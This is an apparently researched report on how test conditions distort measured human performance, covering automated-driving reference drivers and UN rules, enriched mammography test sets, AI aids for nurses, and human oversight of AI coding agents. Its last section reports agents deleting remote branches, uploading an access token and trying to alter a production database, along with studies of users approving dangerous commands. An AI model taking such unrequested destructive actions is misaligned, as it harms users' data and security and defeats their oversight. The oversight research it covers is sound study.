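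The method is called *counterfactual simulation*. The researchers reconstructed the paths of both cars from the video, marking the position of the car that cut in. They found the moment when the volunteer's car began to slow, which they defined as a deceleration of 0.2 m/s². From that point, they replaced the real driver's response with a constant speed and let one of the reference drivers brake when its rules required. The other car always followed its original path.

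Near-crashes are useful for testing a reference driver because a person avoided a collision in each one. A reference driver that represents a competent and careful person should avoid those collisions too.

The researchers also ran each event with no braking, and the cars collided in 24 of the 38.

| Result in the 38 events | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the person | 7 | 28 |
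| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the person | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The first model braked later than the person in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. It crashed in three events, or 13% of the 24 that needed a response. It did not brake in four events, none of which ended in a crash. In three of these four, the time to collision was above 2 s when the model was ready to brake, and kept rising because the other car sped up.

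The results for the other car's position are similar. In 63% of the events, the real drivers began to slow while that car was still entirely in its own lane. The first model did so in 35% of the events in which it braked, and the second in 71%. In five events, the second model braked more than 2 s before the real driver did, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

The two medians differ by 1.2 s, which is more than the first model's response time. Yet the annex presents both models as representing the same competent and careful driver and does not rank them.

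### Limits of the sample

The first model crashed in three of the 24 events, which are too few to estimate its crash rate precisely. If they were a random sample of dangerous cut-ins, the model's true crash rate in such cut-ins could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%.

The near-crashes were not a random sample. An earlier project had found 685 cut-in events in the database, reviewed the first 209 usable near-crashes and kept 51. It dropped events at very low speed, events in which the driver steered instead of braking, and events in which distraction had contributed. Olleja and colleagues then removed 13 more, mostly because the other car was hard to see in the video, leaving 38. Leaving out distracted drivers is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to represent a careful driver, but it makes the human drivers in the comparison quicker to react than drivers in general.

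A sample of near-crashes also excludes drivers who responded too late, because they would have crashed. None of the 38 drivers crashed, so no model could have beaten them on that measure. The first model's three crashes therefore do not show that it is worse than a typical driver, but they do show that it failed in some situations where an attentive person succeeded. That is enough to question its use as a standard for calling crashes unpreventable.

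The sample probably also lacks some of the most careful drivers. SHRP2 identified its events partly by hard braking, so someone who noticed the other car early and slowed gently might never have produced an event. That person's response could have been closer to the second model's. Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues point out that less experienced drivers tend to detect hazards more slowly.

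The timing comparison is also imperfect because a car can decelerate at 0.2 m/s² when its driver only lifts a foot from the accelerator, whereas the models' response times are measured to the start of braking. This difference may account for some of the first model's median delay of half a second. In other events, the driver may have slowed for a reason unrelated to the car cutting in.

None of this is a reason to dismiss the three crashes. All three happened when the other car moved sideways relatively fast, which suggests a specific fault in the model rather than noise in the data.

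### Excused crashes and impossible standards

In the hypothetical cut-in, the first model can avoid a crash only if the slower car is at least 21 m ahead. A driver who brakes half a second sooner closes 5 m less before braking, so 16 m is enough. If the slower car is between 16 and 21 m ahead, this driver avoids a crash that counts as unpreventable under the model.

Suppose an assessor tests an automated car on cut-ins at distances spread evenly from 5 to 25 m, and the car crashes whenever the distance is below 20 m. The first model would also crash at any distance below 21 m, so by that standard none of the car's crashes were preventable. The quicker driver would avoid a crash at 16 m or more. Judged against that driver, the same car crashed in 44% of the preventable cases, because it crashed from 16 to 20 m, which is 4 m of the 9 m range between 16 and 25 m.

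An overly quick reference driver has the opposite effect. If it began braking 0.7 s before the quicker person and braked equally hard, it would avoid every crash at distances of 9 m or more. An automated car as good as that person would then fail at distances between 9 and 16 m.

Setting too strict a standard often does no harm to crash avoidance itself, but a manufacturer might satisfy the second model by making the car brake whenever a vehicle in the next lane drifts slightly. Olleja and colleagues warn that such a car could annoy its users and endanger drivers behind it, who would not expect it to brake. A very strict standard could also keep a car off the road that would be safer than the people currently driving.

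The first model's error is more worrying for anyone who wants to know whether an approved vehicle is as safe as claimed. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is neither competent nor careful, and that the second may be too careful. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger, because the first model crashed where people did not. To show that the second model sets a standard careful drivers can't meet, researchers would need crashes that the model avoided and careful drivers did not, but the people in this sample had no crashes.

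### When the response time starts

The first model's response time of 1.15 s is realistic, but the model still reacts too late, at least in quick cut-ins, partly because the 1.15 s starts too late.

A lane change has no single moment from which to time a driver's reaction, unlike a laboratory test in which the experimenter switches on a red light and starts timing. The car may indicate, speed up, edge towards the line and then cross it, and a person watching can become suspicious at any of these points. In the first model, the reaction time starts only when the car is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, and it is always 1.15 s, however fast the car is moving.

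In this example, the lanes are 3.5 m wide, the cars are 1.8 m wide, and both cars start in the middle of their lanes. If the other car moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, it has crossed the line by about 10 cm when the reference driver starts to brake. At 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 m over the line and already in front of the automated car. A person would have had good reason to respond sooner to the faster car, but the model uses the same delay for both.

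Shortening the model's response time from 1.15 s to 0.6 s would not fix this. The model would do better in quick cut-ins but might brake unnecessarily early in slow ones. Olleja and colleagues recommend making the response depend on urgency, for example through the other car's sideways speed. They cite earlier research on rear-end emergencies in which urgency affected how soon drivers braked. They also suggest measuring how close drivers let other vehicles come before feeling uncomfortable, and using that limit to narrow down when a response should begin.

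In surprise-based models, reaction time is measured from the moment evidence first contradicts what the driver expected. For example, a driver normally expects the car in the next lane to stay there. Small movements fit that expectation and need no response. A movement that would be very unlikely if the car were staying in its lane makes the driver revise the expectation, and this revision prompts the response.

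One can put a number on surprise by asking how probable an observation was under the old expectation:

surprise = −log P(observation | what the driver expected)

Less probable observations produce larger surprise. If sideways speeds in ordinary lane keeping follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s, a car will drift towards the driver at 0.2 m/s or more about 9% of the time, so seeing this causes little surprise. A drift of 0.6 m/s or more occurs only about 3 times in 100,000. The driver can therefore conclude almost at once that a car drifting that fast is changing lane, even while it is still close to the centre of its own lane.

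This deals with both faults. A slow drift doesn't trigger braking just because the paths might cross in six seconds, and a fast one can trigger it before reaching a fixed line. However, the model needs a description of what drivers expect, which differs between an empty motorway and a slip road where everyone is merging.

### Waymo's attentive driver

In 2024, Engström and colleagues at Waymo, which operates driverless cars, published a reference driver of this kind called NIEON, short for a non-impaired road user with eyes on the conflict. As Olleja and colleagues describe it, the driver updates their beliefs when they notice something that violates their earlier expectations, and this update determines when the driver responds. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering the approach for future benchmarks but did not test it on their 38 near-crashes.

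The name describes an idealised driver who is never impaired and always looks at the developing conflict. Real drivers are sometimes drunk or tired and often look away from the road, so drivers on an actual motorway would respond later on average. Erring in this direction is safer for a benchmark, because an automated vehicle has to beat a better driver. The idealised driver also fits the phrase "competent and careful" reasonably well.

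NIEON would be a poor choice in other roles. Using it to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had gives too low a number, which understates the automated vehicle's advantage over real traffic. If it represents the person supervising a partly automated car, the car will look too safe, for the same reason as in the aircraft simulations.

It also needs to be used carefully as a benchmark, because someone has to decide what the driver expected and which observation first contradicted that expectation. An analyst working from a recording knows that a conflict is coming, so the first hint of it may seem more obvious than it did at the time. That would start the reaction time too early and make the benchmark too strict. An analyst who waits for unmistakable evidence would start it too late and excuse crashes. A few tenths of a second either way can change the verdict, as the cut-in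 example shows.

The company that developed the model has a stake in it, because its own vehicles face such comparisons. This doesn't make the model wrong, and publishing it lets others check it. But the demand that Olleja and colleagues make of the UN models applies equally here. Independent researchers should test a benchmark on near-crashes and crashes of each type it is meant to cover, not only on everyday driving. Good results for rear-end conflicts would not show that it works for cut-ins.

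### The rules in 2026

Regulators still use the phrase "competent and careful", although confidence in any single model of such a driver has not lasted. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, with support from the EU, the UK, the United States, China, Japan and Canada. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Bennett Jones, 2026) identifies the two parallel texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Both require an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

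Neither took effect everywhere at once. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice on 30 July giving countries six months to object to Regulation 185. The regulation therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. The global text is not enforceable in Canada, for example, until Canada writes it into its own law.

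The new rules leave the choice of benchmark much more open than Regulation 157 does. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a co-chair of the drafting group explaining in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Manufacturers must also show that their virtual testing tools are credible, which ought to include any simulated driver they rely on.

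A separate guidance document covers how to apply the human standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a UK proposal from May 2026 that manufacturers should explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would achieve and how they apply the concept, taking account of national differences. A revised draft calls the competent and careful driver a general concept and a "technology-neutral comparator". GlobalAutoRegs reports that the draft lets manufacturers use reference drivers, behaviour-based approaches or a combination, without presuming that any of these is better. The draft also says manufacturers should select, process and interpret data on human drivers appropriately. The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical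 Regulation* (2026).

This flexibility is useful because no authority has to approve a city taxi using a model designed for motorway cut-ins. But two manufacturers could meet the same standard with reference drivers whose reaction times differ by half a second. Olleja and colleagues could find the faults in the Regulation 157 models because the rules and parameters were public and open-source versions existed. If a manufacturer's reference driver appears only in a confidential safety case, the approval authority may be the only outsider able to check it for faults.

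Monitoring after release should eventually expose a vehicle that crashes in situations where careful drivers do not, but by then other road users will have been exposed to the risk that the benchmark was supposed to reveal beforehand.

UN Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems, covers cars that still need supervision. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, says the system may not fully comply with every country's traffic rules during some manoeuvres, and treats the driver's continued involvement as compensating for this. It also warns that drivers tend to trust a better system more and may supervise it less. Drivers may therefore pay less attention because the system usually works, even though their attention is supposed to make up for its shortcomings.

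## Clinicians who know that disease is common in the test set

A radiologist who takes part in a reading test knows that cancer is common in the test, because the testers often say so and it soon becomes obvious. Fewer than 1 mammogram in 100 shows cancer in routine screening, but half of them may in a test. The radiologist still doesn't know which mammograms show cancer, so this is much less foreknowledge than the FAA's pilots had when they knew which switch to use.

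Knowing that disease is common in the test set mostly affects whether clinicians report a problem, not how quickly they report it. At one hospital, radiologists missed 30% of a set of cancers during ordinary work but only 12% of the same cancers in a laboratory test. Other studies found no difference or the opposite effect. This disagreement matters for AI reading aids because developers often test them on similar sets of cases.

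### How the base rate moves the threshold

Many mammograms are ambiguous. In effect, a reader judges how suspicious each one looks and recalls the woman for further tests if the suspicion passes some threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms.

Suppose a reader's suspicion scores for healthy cases follow a bell curve, and cancers score two standard deviations higher on average. The table shows how that reader would do with a low threshold (0.8 standard deviations above the healthy average) and a high one (1.5), in a test set and in a clinic with the same number of cancers.

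| Cases | Threshold | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set: 50 cancers, 50 healthy | Low | 44 | 6 | 11 |
| Test set: 50 cancers, 50 healthy | High | 35 | 15 | 3 |
| Clinic: 50 cancers, 9,950 healthy | Low | 44 | 6 | 2,108 |
| Clinic: 50 cancers, 9,950 healthy | High | 35 | 15 | 665 |

In the test set, the low threshold finds nine more cancers and raises only eight more false alarms, so it is the easy choice. In the clinic, finding nine more cancers means raising more than 1,400 extra false alarms, each of which leads to further tests for a healthy woman. A sensible clinician could therefore use the low threshold in the test and the high one at work, and the inflation factor for missed cancers would be 2.5.

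More generally, a reader who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should recall a woman when

P(evidence | cancer) / P(evidence | healthy) > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the base rate. The factor (1 − p)/p is 1 in the test set and 199 in the clinic. Real readers don't calculate this, and they needn't adjust by anything like a factor of 199 for the effect to matter. Moving from the low threshold to the high one in the table corresponds to a factor of only about four.

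The reader's skill is the same at both thresholds, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.92. The AUC, a common measure of skill, is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer looks more suspicious to the reader than a randomly chosen healthy case. A study that reports only the AUC would not show the change from 6 missed cancers to 15.

### Why test sets contain so many cancers

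Testers add extra positive cases, or *enrich* the set, because cancers are rare in screening. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, collected the clinical records of American radiologists. The 58 who had read enough cancers to be included had seen an average of 26 cancers each in three years. If a radiologist finds 80% of 26 cancers, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%, a range too wide to tell a good reader from a mediocre one.

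A laboratory test without enrichment would be impractical. At the base rate in the table, a test with 50 cancers needs 10,000 mammograms. The radiologists in one laboratory study took about three hours to read 100, so each volunteer would need about 300 hours.

Some researchers have argued that disease prevalence has little or no effect on how people read cases. If it had none, enriching a test set with disease would not distort the results. Health Imaging's *Radiology* quotes them as saying that studies could then aim for "the highest statistical power per unit observer effort".

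### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect of prevalence in a working clinic. They assembled 100 digital mammograms, half of them from women who showed no cancer for at least two years afterwards. The other half showed cancers that screening had caught either at the time or a year or two later. In the later cases, the cancer was visible on the earlier image in hindsight.

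Over nine months, the researchers slipped these cases under invented names into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an academic hospital. Each case went to only one radiologist. The added cases raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case, although all had agreed to take part in a study. Nine months after the last case, six of the 14 read all 100 in a single laboratory session.

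In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%), compared with 12% in the laboratory. They wrongly recalled 20% of the healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 15 missed cancers were visible, since all six laboratory readers found the same seven and at least one reader found each of the others.

The inflation factor is again 2.5, but 15 misses are too few to estimate it precisely. The true clinical miss rate for such cases could plausibly be between 19% and 44%, which would put the factor between about 1.6 and 3.7.

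A higher threshold doesn't fully explain these results. According to the bell-curve model, readers who miss 12% of cancers and wrongly recall 27% of healthy women would wrongly recall only about 10% after raising their threshold enough to miss 30%. The radiologists in the clinic wrongly recalled 20%, so they may also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Perhaps they stopped searching sooner, which Evans and colleagues describe as another typical response to rare targets. With only 50 cases of each kind, though, the gap could be due to chance.

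The researchers acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. They doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should try harder for real patients. However, false alarms have consequences only in the clinic, which would make radiologists more reluctant to report a possible cancer there even if cancer were equally common in both places.

The laboratory figure is too good under either explanation, so someone estimating how many cancers a clinic will miss doesn't need to decide between them. The distinction matters a lot for designing a better test, because using fewer cancers would correct only the part of the error that comes from prevalence.

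### Radiologists who did better at work

*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) found the reverse in an earlier experiment. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. Both groups of images contained extra positive cases. Each radiologist read 276 to 300 mammograms, and the researchers compared their decisions with the original clinical ones.

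On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035). They also differed less from one another there (P < 0.01), whereas the airline pilots described earlier varied more when emergencies came unexpectedly. *The "laboratory" effect* concludes that laboratory experiments may poorly represent both the level and the spread of clinical performance.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, offer a likely reason for the conflict with the later result. Gur's radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. Working without it could have made them miss more cancers than their awareness of the high prevalence helped them find. No one has rerun the experiment with the computer aid in both places, so this remains a guess.

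Soh and colleagues tried to remove such differences. Ten expert readers from the screening service in New South Wales, Australia, each reread 200 mammograms from their own past work. Neither sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) nor specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) differed significantly between the clinic and the tests. But median sensitivity was higher in the tests, and the researchers warn that test sets may inflate it.

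The selection of cases could explain that increase even if prevalence had no effect. Each set was meant to contain ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity at 50%. Missed cancers are much rarer than that in practice, and five of the ten readers had not missed enough in five years to fill their sets. Readers who see their missed cancers again will probably find some of them, whatever they know about the base rate. Five other experts read one of these sets twice, and their median sensitivity was 70% both times.

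A similar problem affects the larger comparison by Miglioretti and colleagues. Each of 83 radiologists read one of four test sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them later read a fifth set. Cancers made up 14% or 28% of each set. The radiologists knew that the sets contained extra cancers but not how many. They found 72% to 83% of the cancers, depending on the set, compared with 73% to 83% when radiologists had read the same images in the clinic.

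That is good evidence against a large prevalence effect on misses, but it is not conclusive. Most of the clinical readings came from other radiologists. The digitised films were also less clear than the originals, which would produce more misses in the test and could hide a prevalence effect.

Specificity was higher in the tests (62% to 69%) than in the clinic (47% to 62%), although readers with a lower threshold should have raised more false alarms. But the participating radiologists averaged 91% specificity in their everyday work, so the test sets must have contained unusually many healthy women whom the clinic had wrongly recalled. A second reading would clear some of them by chance.

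Test sets were also poor at ranking radiologists. When 14% of the test cases were cancers, many of them hard to see, radiologists who found more cancers in the test tended only moderately to find more at work (a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match). When 28% were cancers, the correlations were close to zero, so a hospital that used such a test to choose its best readers would be choosing almost at random.

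### Expected prevalence and time spent looking

In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011) showed 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays twice, changing only what they were told about how many were abnormal. Half the images showed possible tumours. One group was told there were nine abnormal images for one viewing and 15 for the other. A second group was told 15 and 22, and a third was told 15 for one viewing and given no number for the other.

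Expectation had no significant effect on accuracy. However, accuracy was measured from the same kind of curve as the AUC, which is unaffected by changes of threshold. Even the lowest prevalence the radiologists were told, nine in 30, is 30%, far above anything in screening. So the experiment doesn't rule out a large effect between prevalences of 50% and 1%.

When the radiologists expected more abnormal images, they did look at each image for longer and fix their gaze on more points. If this trend continues down to a prevalence of 1%, clinical readers would search less thoroughly than volunteers in an enriched test. The false-alarm figures from the planted mammograms also weakly support this.

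An experiment from 2003 with 14 readers and five levels of prevalence found no effect on the AUC either. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reanalysed the data in *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* and found that readers' confidence ratings did depend on prevalence. Evans and colleagues take this as a sign that the readers' threshold shifted. But according to Miglioretti and colleagues, readers were more confident that an abnormality was present when prevalence was lower, which would be surprising if low prevalence made them stricter.

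Readers' thresholds may also shift during a session. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes research in which sensitivity fell and specificity rose over a long session. The researchers suggested that radiologists start out primed to find cancers and become less so as they find few. If so, a short test would measure radiologists only during the most alert part of their working day.

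These studies support the claim that prevalence can have a large effect on missed cancers, but not the use of 2.5 as a correction for every test set. That estimate comes from one hospital, and in other studies differences in image quality, computer aids or case selection were big enough to hide or reverse the effect.

### AI aids in enriched studies and in use

In a typical reader study of an AI aid, several clinicians interpret the same enriched set of cases with and without the AI. Comparing the two readings removes some of the error, since the clinicians know both times that disease is common. But prevalence also changes how likely an alert from the AI is to be correct.

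Suppose the AI flags 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy cases. In a test set that is half cancers, 90% of its flags are correct, but in a clinic where 1 case in 200 is a cancer, only about 4% are correct. A radiologist who has dismissed twenty false flags in a row may well dismiss the next one too, so the AI could help less in the clinic than in the study.

The reader also misses more cancers in the clinic, so an AI aid has more to correct there. In the earlier table, the unaided reader misses 6 of 50 cancers in the test and 15 in the clinic. If the AI flags 90% of the missed cancers and the reader acts on 80% of those flags, the reader catches about four more cancers in the test. In the clinic, the reader would catch as many more by acting on only 32% of the correct flags. This assumes that the AI detects the cancers the reader missed as well as it detects the others, which is optimistic.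 An enriched study can therefore understate or overstate the benefit of an AI aid, depending on how much false flags erode the reader's trust.

Only data from real use can settle this. Sweden's MASAI trial and Germany's PRAIM study compared the number of cancers found per thousand women screened with and without AI, and both found more with AI. This suggests that the benefit can persist when cancer is as rare as it is in real screening. However, the AI in both studies also sorted the mammograms by how suspicious they were, so the results apply to the whole workflow and can't be used to work out how much of the gain measured in any particular reader study carried over.

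There is too little evidence to say whether the measured benefits of AI at the hospital bedside held up in use. About 2% of patients admitted to US hospitals suddenly get worse, and *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* examines software that predicts which ones will. It cites a review of 14 such systems in use, only one of which had a published accuracy figure from after its introduction. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a 2026 review, reports that AI systems, including commercial sepsis predictors, performed substantially worse across real hospitals than during development. That finding concerns the software alone, and a nurse might compensate for some of its errors or be misled by them.

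Newer systems have had even less testing with the people who will use them. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, also from 2026, found 13 reports on AI that can carry out nursing tasks by itself. Only two of these reports evaluated nurses and AI working together live.

### Joint Activity Testing

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, developed Joint Activity Testing to measure how clinicians perform when the AI is wrong. Testers give people a range of difficult cases in which the AI does well, moderately or badly, and report the results separately for each level of AI performance instead of averaging them.

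Their largest experiment appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients in a simulated remote-monitoring task. They saw vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they had no AI help, a predicted probability of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

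Participants were scored on how well they separated emergencies from other cases. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that they did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Suppose people without AI rate emergencies four points higher than other cases on average. A 60% improvement would widen that gap to 6.4 points, while a 120% deterioration would leave emergencies rated 0.8 points lower than other cases.

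Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the notes contradicted it. Participants handled some of these cases easily without AI but got them wrong after seeing a misleading prediction. So a hospital can't assume that a nurse who would judge a patient correctly alone will catch an AI's errors.

An average would have hidden this. If we take the middle of each range and ignore the cases in between, a gain of 60% outweighs a loss of 108% as long as the AI is right in more than about 64% of cases. An AI that is right 95% of the time would improve the average by about half, but nurses would still fail badly in the other 5%. If that 5% includes most of the unusual emergencies, the average is a poor guide to how many patients will be harmed.

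Joint Activity Testing reports results for each level separately, so an analyst can reweight them by how often the AI is right in a particular hospital. This makes the method better than a single score at handling an unrealistic mix of cases. But reweighting assumes that people respond to a wrong prediction the same way no matter how rare wrong predictions are, and the mammography results give us reason to doubt that.

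The experiment also lacked several deployment conditions. Ten cases per participant can't reproduce a base rate of 2%, because 82% of participants would then see no emergency. (The cases came from intensive care, where emergencies are more common than that.) Participants had no other patients to care for and had not spent months using the software. A nurse who has watched it make correct predictions for months might check it less than a student using it for the first time, and a wrong prediction could do more harm. But a nurse on a ward can also examine the patient, ask a colleague and change their mind when the next reading arrives. The experiment recorded levels of concern rather than treatment, so it can't show how often a misleading prediction would have delayed care or for how long. Nearly all the participants were students, and there were too few licensed nurses to estimate separately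 how experienced staff would do.

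## People supervising AI agents

A nurse who doubts an AI's prediction can examine the patient before anyone acts on it, but an AI agent acts on its own conclusions, so its user may learn of a mistake only from the damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. Agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a production database.

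Developers often rely on the user to stop such actions. The few experiments that measure how well users do this suggest that users fail mostly because they don't notice that anything is wrong, even while they are checking. Slow reactions seem to be a minor part of the problem.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes reviewing an agent's work afterwards from monitoring it in real time, which includes approving actions when the agent pauses to ask. The table separates approving from watching because they leave the user very different amounts of time to respond.

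| Form of supervision | Response time | Available time |
|---|---|---|
| Approving requests | From the moment the request appears until the user refuses it | Unlimited while the agent waits, none once the user approves |
| Watching live | From the first visible sign of trouble until the user presses stop | Until the harmful action takes effect |
| Reviewing afterwards | From the first sign in the results or the log until the user starts to repair the damage | Until the damage becomes permanent, so none if the action was irreversible |

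When an agent waits for approval, the user effectively always has time to respond, so preventing harm depends entirely on whether the user notices that the request is dangerous.

Someone watching live has much less time. Suppose an agent displays a command to delete a database and runs it half a second later. A user who reacted like the surprised drivers in the braking example, whose median reaction time was 1.5 s, would be too late to stop it 99.9% of the time, and nobody could recover the data without a backup.

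Supervisors have more time to intervene if an earlier step reveals the problem. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the remote branches, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the local ones. A user who recognised the mistake at the listing step could have stopped the agent before it issued the command. But listing branches is harmless in itself, and few people would see it as a sign that they needed to act.

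Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works well when the user can undo them, as with edits to files under version control. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a checkpoint after a payment, a sent message or a changed record comes too late. They looked for safeguards in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described a record of what the agent did, but only 6 made clear when someone could intervene, and only 2 how to recover from a wrong action. Developers may have safeguards that they don't publish, which these counts would miss.

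The first sign can also be hard to find. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read. In a biology laboratory they observed, an agent was supposed to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies but used a single fly to represent the group. By chance, the result fell within the permitted error. Anyone who checked only the result would have seen no sign of the mistake, so their response time would never have started.

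### How often users approve

Anthropic has published figures from real use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Users accepted 93% of permission requests according to the earlier post, and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

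*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports about agents and files partly to problems with user review. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any code. Even a fresh and attentive user would probably approve it.

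If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, so a high approval rate is not in itself evidence of carelessness. The 97% approval rate does not show how many of the dangerous requests users refused. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex, although a plan may also give them more to disagree with than a request does.

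Checking every request carefully can be a poor use of time. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous and each check takes 30 seconds, a user would spend more than eight hours for each dangerous request found. Because dangerous requests are so rare, users have much the same reason to relax as radiologists do in screening, where few scans show disease.

### Evidence for approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* means that users pay less attention to requests as they receive more of them. To demonstrate it, researchers need to compare how often users catch dangerous requests early and late in a session, which approval rates alone don't measure.

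Anthropic ran a large test of this kind. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

Each tester met one dangerous request without warning, so the experiment comes close to a surprise trial. With a sample this large, chance could move the result by only about two percentage points either way. If anything, knowing about the evaluation should have made the testers more careful. However, they had no code or data of their own to lose, so developers with a production database at stake might well catch more of these requests.

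Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this drop, but testers who clicked through 50 requests may also have been hastier from the start. Anthropic does not report randomising when the dangerous command appeared.

Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it only raised the share of dangerous commands that testers missed from about 83% to 95%, an inflation factor of about 1.14. On these figures, reviewers given more breaks would still miss most dangerous commands.

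Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing human approval with an automatic classifier, so an independent replication would be useful. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and, since 14 August 2026, has been the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Users with this default now see far fewer requests, and a larger share of those may be risky, so the older approval rates may no longer apply to them.

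Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by AI agents in public repositories over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period in the same repositories.

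Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than well-founded trust, because reviewers who had merely learned that the code was good would have kept inspecting it as closely. But good code also needs fewer comments, so the decline in comments fits both explanations. The code may have improved, since all four main agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. However, a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did. This favours habituation, because better agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike.

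Other observations suggest that some users change how they supervise instead of ceasing to supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

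Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect approval fatigue to decades of research on automation. They argue that using an agent for a long time also erodes the skills its user needs to supervise it. The older research makes fatigue plausible, but much of it is about systems other than AI agents.

There is good evidence that users approve nearly every request, and in one large experiment they missed most of the obvious dangers. There is moderate evidence that attention declines with repetition, but only weak evidence that fatigue is the cause.

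### Thirty-six programmers and silent faults

Laboratory studies of agent oversight also use planted faults and short sessions, and participants know that researchers are studying how they work with an agent. As in driving simulators, these conditions should make people more alert than usual, although they have less to lose from a mistake.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent fault, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

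The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses. They had no fixed deadline, so the experiment measured whether they noticed the fault and fixed it, not how fast they reacted.

Dissanayake and colleagues separate three things people may mean by oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how thoroughly participants think they have checked the agent's work and how confident they are in it. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do, such as reading the code or running tests. *Effective oversight* is finding and fixing the fault.

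The tasks came in two rounds, each with one silent fault. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

| What participants did in tasks with a silent fault | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
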